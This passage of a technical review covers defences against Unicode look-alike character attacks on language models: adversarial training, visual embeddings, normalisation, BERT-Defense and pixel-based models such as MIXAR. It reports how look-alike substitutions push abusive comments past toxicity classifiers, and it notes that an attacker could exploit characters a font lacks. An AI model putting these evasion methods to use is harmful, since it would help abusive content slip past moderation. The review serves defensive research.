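where σ(p) is the shielded system's score and s*(p) the unshielded system's relative score. A gain of 17 points therefore means that the shield won back 17% of the original performance.

Under DCES at p = 0.5, adversarial training gained 17 points on chunking and 12 on tagging but did not help pronunciation. Visual embeddings helped pronunciation a lot but made tagging and chunking slightly worse. Together, the two defences gained about 20 points on tagging, more than the sum of their separate effects.

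Eger and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training helps by preparing a system for broken input in general, much like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When they trained with random substitutes instead of look-alikes for tagging and toxic comment detection, this generally helped, but less. The benefit therefore probably comes partly from a general tolerance of damaged text and partly from what the training substitutes look like.

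They also suspect that ELMo's layers dampen the effect of visual embeddings on tagging. To check, they used VELMo to repeat the test of whether a clean comment is closer to its altered copy than to a random comment. At p = 0.4 under DCES, the altered copy was closer for 81% of comments with VELMo and 38% with SELMo. With every character replaced, the figures were 34% and 1%. Information about shapes clearly passes through ELMo's layers, but VELMo's similarity scores were only slightly higher on average.

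Beating a random comment is also easy. The test averages over all the words in a comment, so a comment can pass even if individual words are still too distorted to tag. Without adversarial training, the tagger had learned only from representations of clean words. Training on altered text would have taught it to use VELMo's slightly displaced representations, which may be why combining VELMo with adversarial training worked so well.

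Rule-based recovery undid ECES almost completely at every level, since the nearest standard character to an accented letter is usually the same letter without the accent. Under DCES, combining training with visual embeddings worked better than recovery, except on toxic comments. Two of the paper's examples show the difference. In the comment whose toxicity level had fallen from 3.29 to 0.11 under ECES, recovery raised the level to 3.57, the same as it gave for the clean version, while the combination raised it only to 2.05. In another comment, DCES put a small raised letter into a slur, and the level fell from 3.26 to 0.48. Recovery gave 0.40, and the combination gave 1.78.

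None of the shields made the systems fully robust to DCES. At p = 0.9, chunking with the combined shield still achieved less than 60% of its score on clean text.

### Training for an unknown attack

The 2019 systems trained on look-alikes and then faced look-alikes. A real defender may not know what is coming. Eger and Benz therefore trained RoBERTa under three conditions and tested it on each of their attacks. The table gives the average gain over all attacks, in percentage points of the clean score:

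| Altered text in training | Tagging | Sentence inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of attack as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| Every kind except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different kind | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Eger and Benz call the top row an unrealistic upper bound because the defender would have to know the attack. The middle row is the fairest estimate for a new attack, and its gain on tagging is a quarter of the top row's.

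Look-alikes were easier to defend against than these averages suggest. On toxic comments, training on all the other attacks gained 29 points against look-alikes at the high level, raising RoBERTa's AUCROC from 0.48 to about 0.75, compared with 0.93 on clean text. On sentence inference, the same training gained 20 points at the low level, about half of the loss look-alikes had caused, and gained less at higher levels.

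Training on ordinary typos also helped. At the middle level, it raised tagging scores on text with look-alikes by 10 points, compared with 18 for training on look-alikes. Keyboard typos contain no unusual characters, so much of the benefit may come from a general tolerance of damaged text. On clean text, the trained models usually did slightly worse at tagging and inference and slightly better on toxic comments.

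### Restoring the text first

The easiest way to restore text is Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to a single form. Di Cristofaro explains that Unicode recognises two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents, such as ĉ stored as one character and ĉ stored as a c plus a separate accent, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as the raised ˢ and an ordinary s, or 𝔸 and A, share an abstract meaning but may look different.

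A program can apply both Unicode equivalences (canonical and compatibility), split letters from their accents and then delete the accents. This turns ĉ, ˢ and 𝔸 into plain letters and should undo nearly all of ECES, much as BERT's tokenizer does. But it doesn't change Cyrillic а, which is a separate letter, or Scandinavian ø, whose stroke Unicode doesn't count as a removable accent. DCES contains many substitutes of both kinds.

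Rule-based recovery has almost the opposite strengths. It easily restores Cyrillic а but can miss ˢ. A defender would probably catch more by normalising first and then comparing pictures, or by adding the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. But any of these steps can damage genuine text. Deleting accents turns German schön ("beautiful") into schon ("already"), and swapping Cyrillic letters for Latin ones garbles Russian.

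Restoring one character at a time also ignores the rest of the sentence, which people use when a letter is unclear. BERT-Defense, the program by Keller and colleagues, uses both the characters and the rest of the sentence. It first computes the edit distance between each altered word and the entries in BERT's dictionary of words and word pieces. It then gives each candidate a weight of e^(−distance), so a candidate one edit away counts about 2.7 times as much as one that is two edits away.

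The program then hides one position in the sentence, and BERT estimates which words would fit there. Multiplying the two estimates gives a combined score:

P(word | altered form, context) ∝ P(word | altered form) × P(word | context).

Suppose an altered word is one edit away from both "cat" and "cut". If BERT gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 in that position and "cut" 0.001, the product favours "cat" by 200 to 1. The program repeats this step twice as many times as there are units in the sentence, so that better guesses for some words provide better context for others. Finally, it uses GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to help choose between ways of dividing the text into words.

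This basic version needs no knowledge of the attack. A second version has rules for the kinds of attack in the benchmark. It gives a smaller penalty for swapping characters that look similar and for inserting vowels into a word that has none, and it checks whether a word is an anagram of a dictionary entry. For the look-alike attack, the researchers switched to DCES so that the attack and the defence would not use the same measure of similarity.

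Against most attacks, the basic version perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more of the sentences than an ordinary spellchecker or an earlier program trained on typos. The researchers then asked 27 crowd-workers to restore altered sentences, after showing each of them three worked examples. Four people restored each sentence. The basic version did slightly worse than the crowd-workers, and the version with attack-specific rules matched them on all three measures.

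That result is an average over nine attack conditions, most of which did not involve look-alikes. People struggled badly with fully scrambled words, which the program handles with its anagram rule, but did better than the program on phonetic misspellings. Equal averages therefore don't show that the program reads look-alikes as well as people do. The crowd-workers also made slightly more mistakes than the program when copying clean sentences, so some of their errors were probably carelessness.

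BERT-Defense's errors can also be hard to notice, because when it can't work out a sentence, it tends to produce a different one that makes some sense. For a phonetic misspelling of "Two large dogs running in some grass", the basic version produced a sentence in which the dogs were "rolling in the grass". A spellchecker leaves visible nonsense in such cases. In a moderation system, BERT-Defense could turn an abusive comment into a harmless sentence with no sign of the error.

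### Reading text as an image

Eger and Benz accept that a correction step could probably fix many of RoBERTa's errors, but they think models will eventually have to cope without one. Pixel-based language models are an attempt at this. They extend the idea behind VELMo from single characters to whole lines of text.

Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) introduced an early example, PIXEL, in *Language Modelling with Pixels*. Software draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts the strip into squares. During training, the software hides a quarter of the squares and the model learns to reconstruct their pixels. PIXEL has no vocabulary, so it can process any character that a font can draw. It was more robust than BERT to spelling attacks, but slightly weaker on ordinary text in the Latin alphabet. In English tagging, for example, it scored 96.7% and BERT scored 97.2%.

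PIXEL can't write text, but the model in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) can. It receives each word or word piece as a picture of 50 × 20 pixels and predicts the next word or piece from a normal vocabulary. The researchers compared it with a text-based model of similar size, trained on the same data.

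Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. On clean English passages, the pixel model had a perplexity of 139 and its twin 269. With 10% of characters replaced, these rose to 185 and 18,581. At 20%, the twin reached 46,543, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 32,001 entries in its vocabulary.

However, the gap is misleadingly large. Yang and colleagues assumed that the pixel model's altered text would divide into the same units as the clean text, while the twin received the broken-up text. In practice, substitutes usually change the division, and a defender has no clean copy to consult. On a sentiment test under the same assumption, the twin lost only about twice as much accuracy as the pixel model.

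Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *MIXAR*, avoided this problem by drawing the altered text as it stood. Their model, from the University of Edinburgh, also writes in pictures, which a separate model then transcribes. They replaced letters with look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's confusable characters and gave the same text to MIXAR, GPT-2 and MGPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained on MIXAR's multilingual data. One task was to supply the last word of a passage. The other, called bAbI, asks where a character is after a short story about people moving between rooms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each replacement rate:

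| Task and model | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word: GPT-2 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Last word: MGPT-2 | 26.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Last word: MIXAR, 477 million parameters | 13.4 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| bAbI: GPT-2 | 41.4 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| bAbI: MGPT-2 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| bAbI: MIXAR, 477 million parameters | 34.6 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 3.6 |

With 10% of letters changed, MIXAR kept between 54% and 83% of its clean accuracy across the tasks and two model sizes tested, while the text-based models kept between 26% and 56%. MIXAR's advantage comes partly from its lower starting accuracy, and GPT-2 still answered more bAbI questions correctly at this level. The absolute scores are also low. On translated versions of bAbI, always naming the most common place would be right 18.8% of the time. If the English version is similar, MIXAR did no better than that at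 this level.

The decline is surprising, because the altered text looks almost the same as the original to a person. At 50% replacement, the larger MIXAR's bAbI score fell to 2.2%. Small differences in how a letter is drawn evidently affect the model a great deal. Hu and colleagues also tested two fonts that were not used in training. They report a sharp drop in performance, without giving figures, and suggest that the cause was training with essentially one font.

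A defender who chooses the font is still vulnerable. MIXAR's main font, for example, covers only 174 of 304 Cyrillic characters, and the software takes the missing ones from other fonts. An attacker could pick characters that the main font lacks. The researchers limited their attack to characters that their chosen fonts draw as true look-alikes, so a real attack might be more severe. Training on many fonts, as in the 2023 work on learned character similarity, might help.

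MIXAR and the Munich model are tiny by current standards, and much larger vision-language models can also take in images. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these larger models can read distorted writing. They cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and joined the pieces into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half over the other in red and green. Ten people read everything correctly, while the best models read about 5% of the idioms and 20% of the English words.

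The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One of the instructions for the English words may have misled them, since it described the halves as "diagonally fused" when they lay on top of each other. Unlike these distortions, VIPER leaves every character whole and in its own place, which should make its text easier to read from a picture. Zhang and colleagues found that image input alone did not give those models human-like reading, but they did not test look-alike characters, so their results don't show how well the models would read VIPER text.
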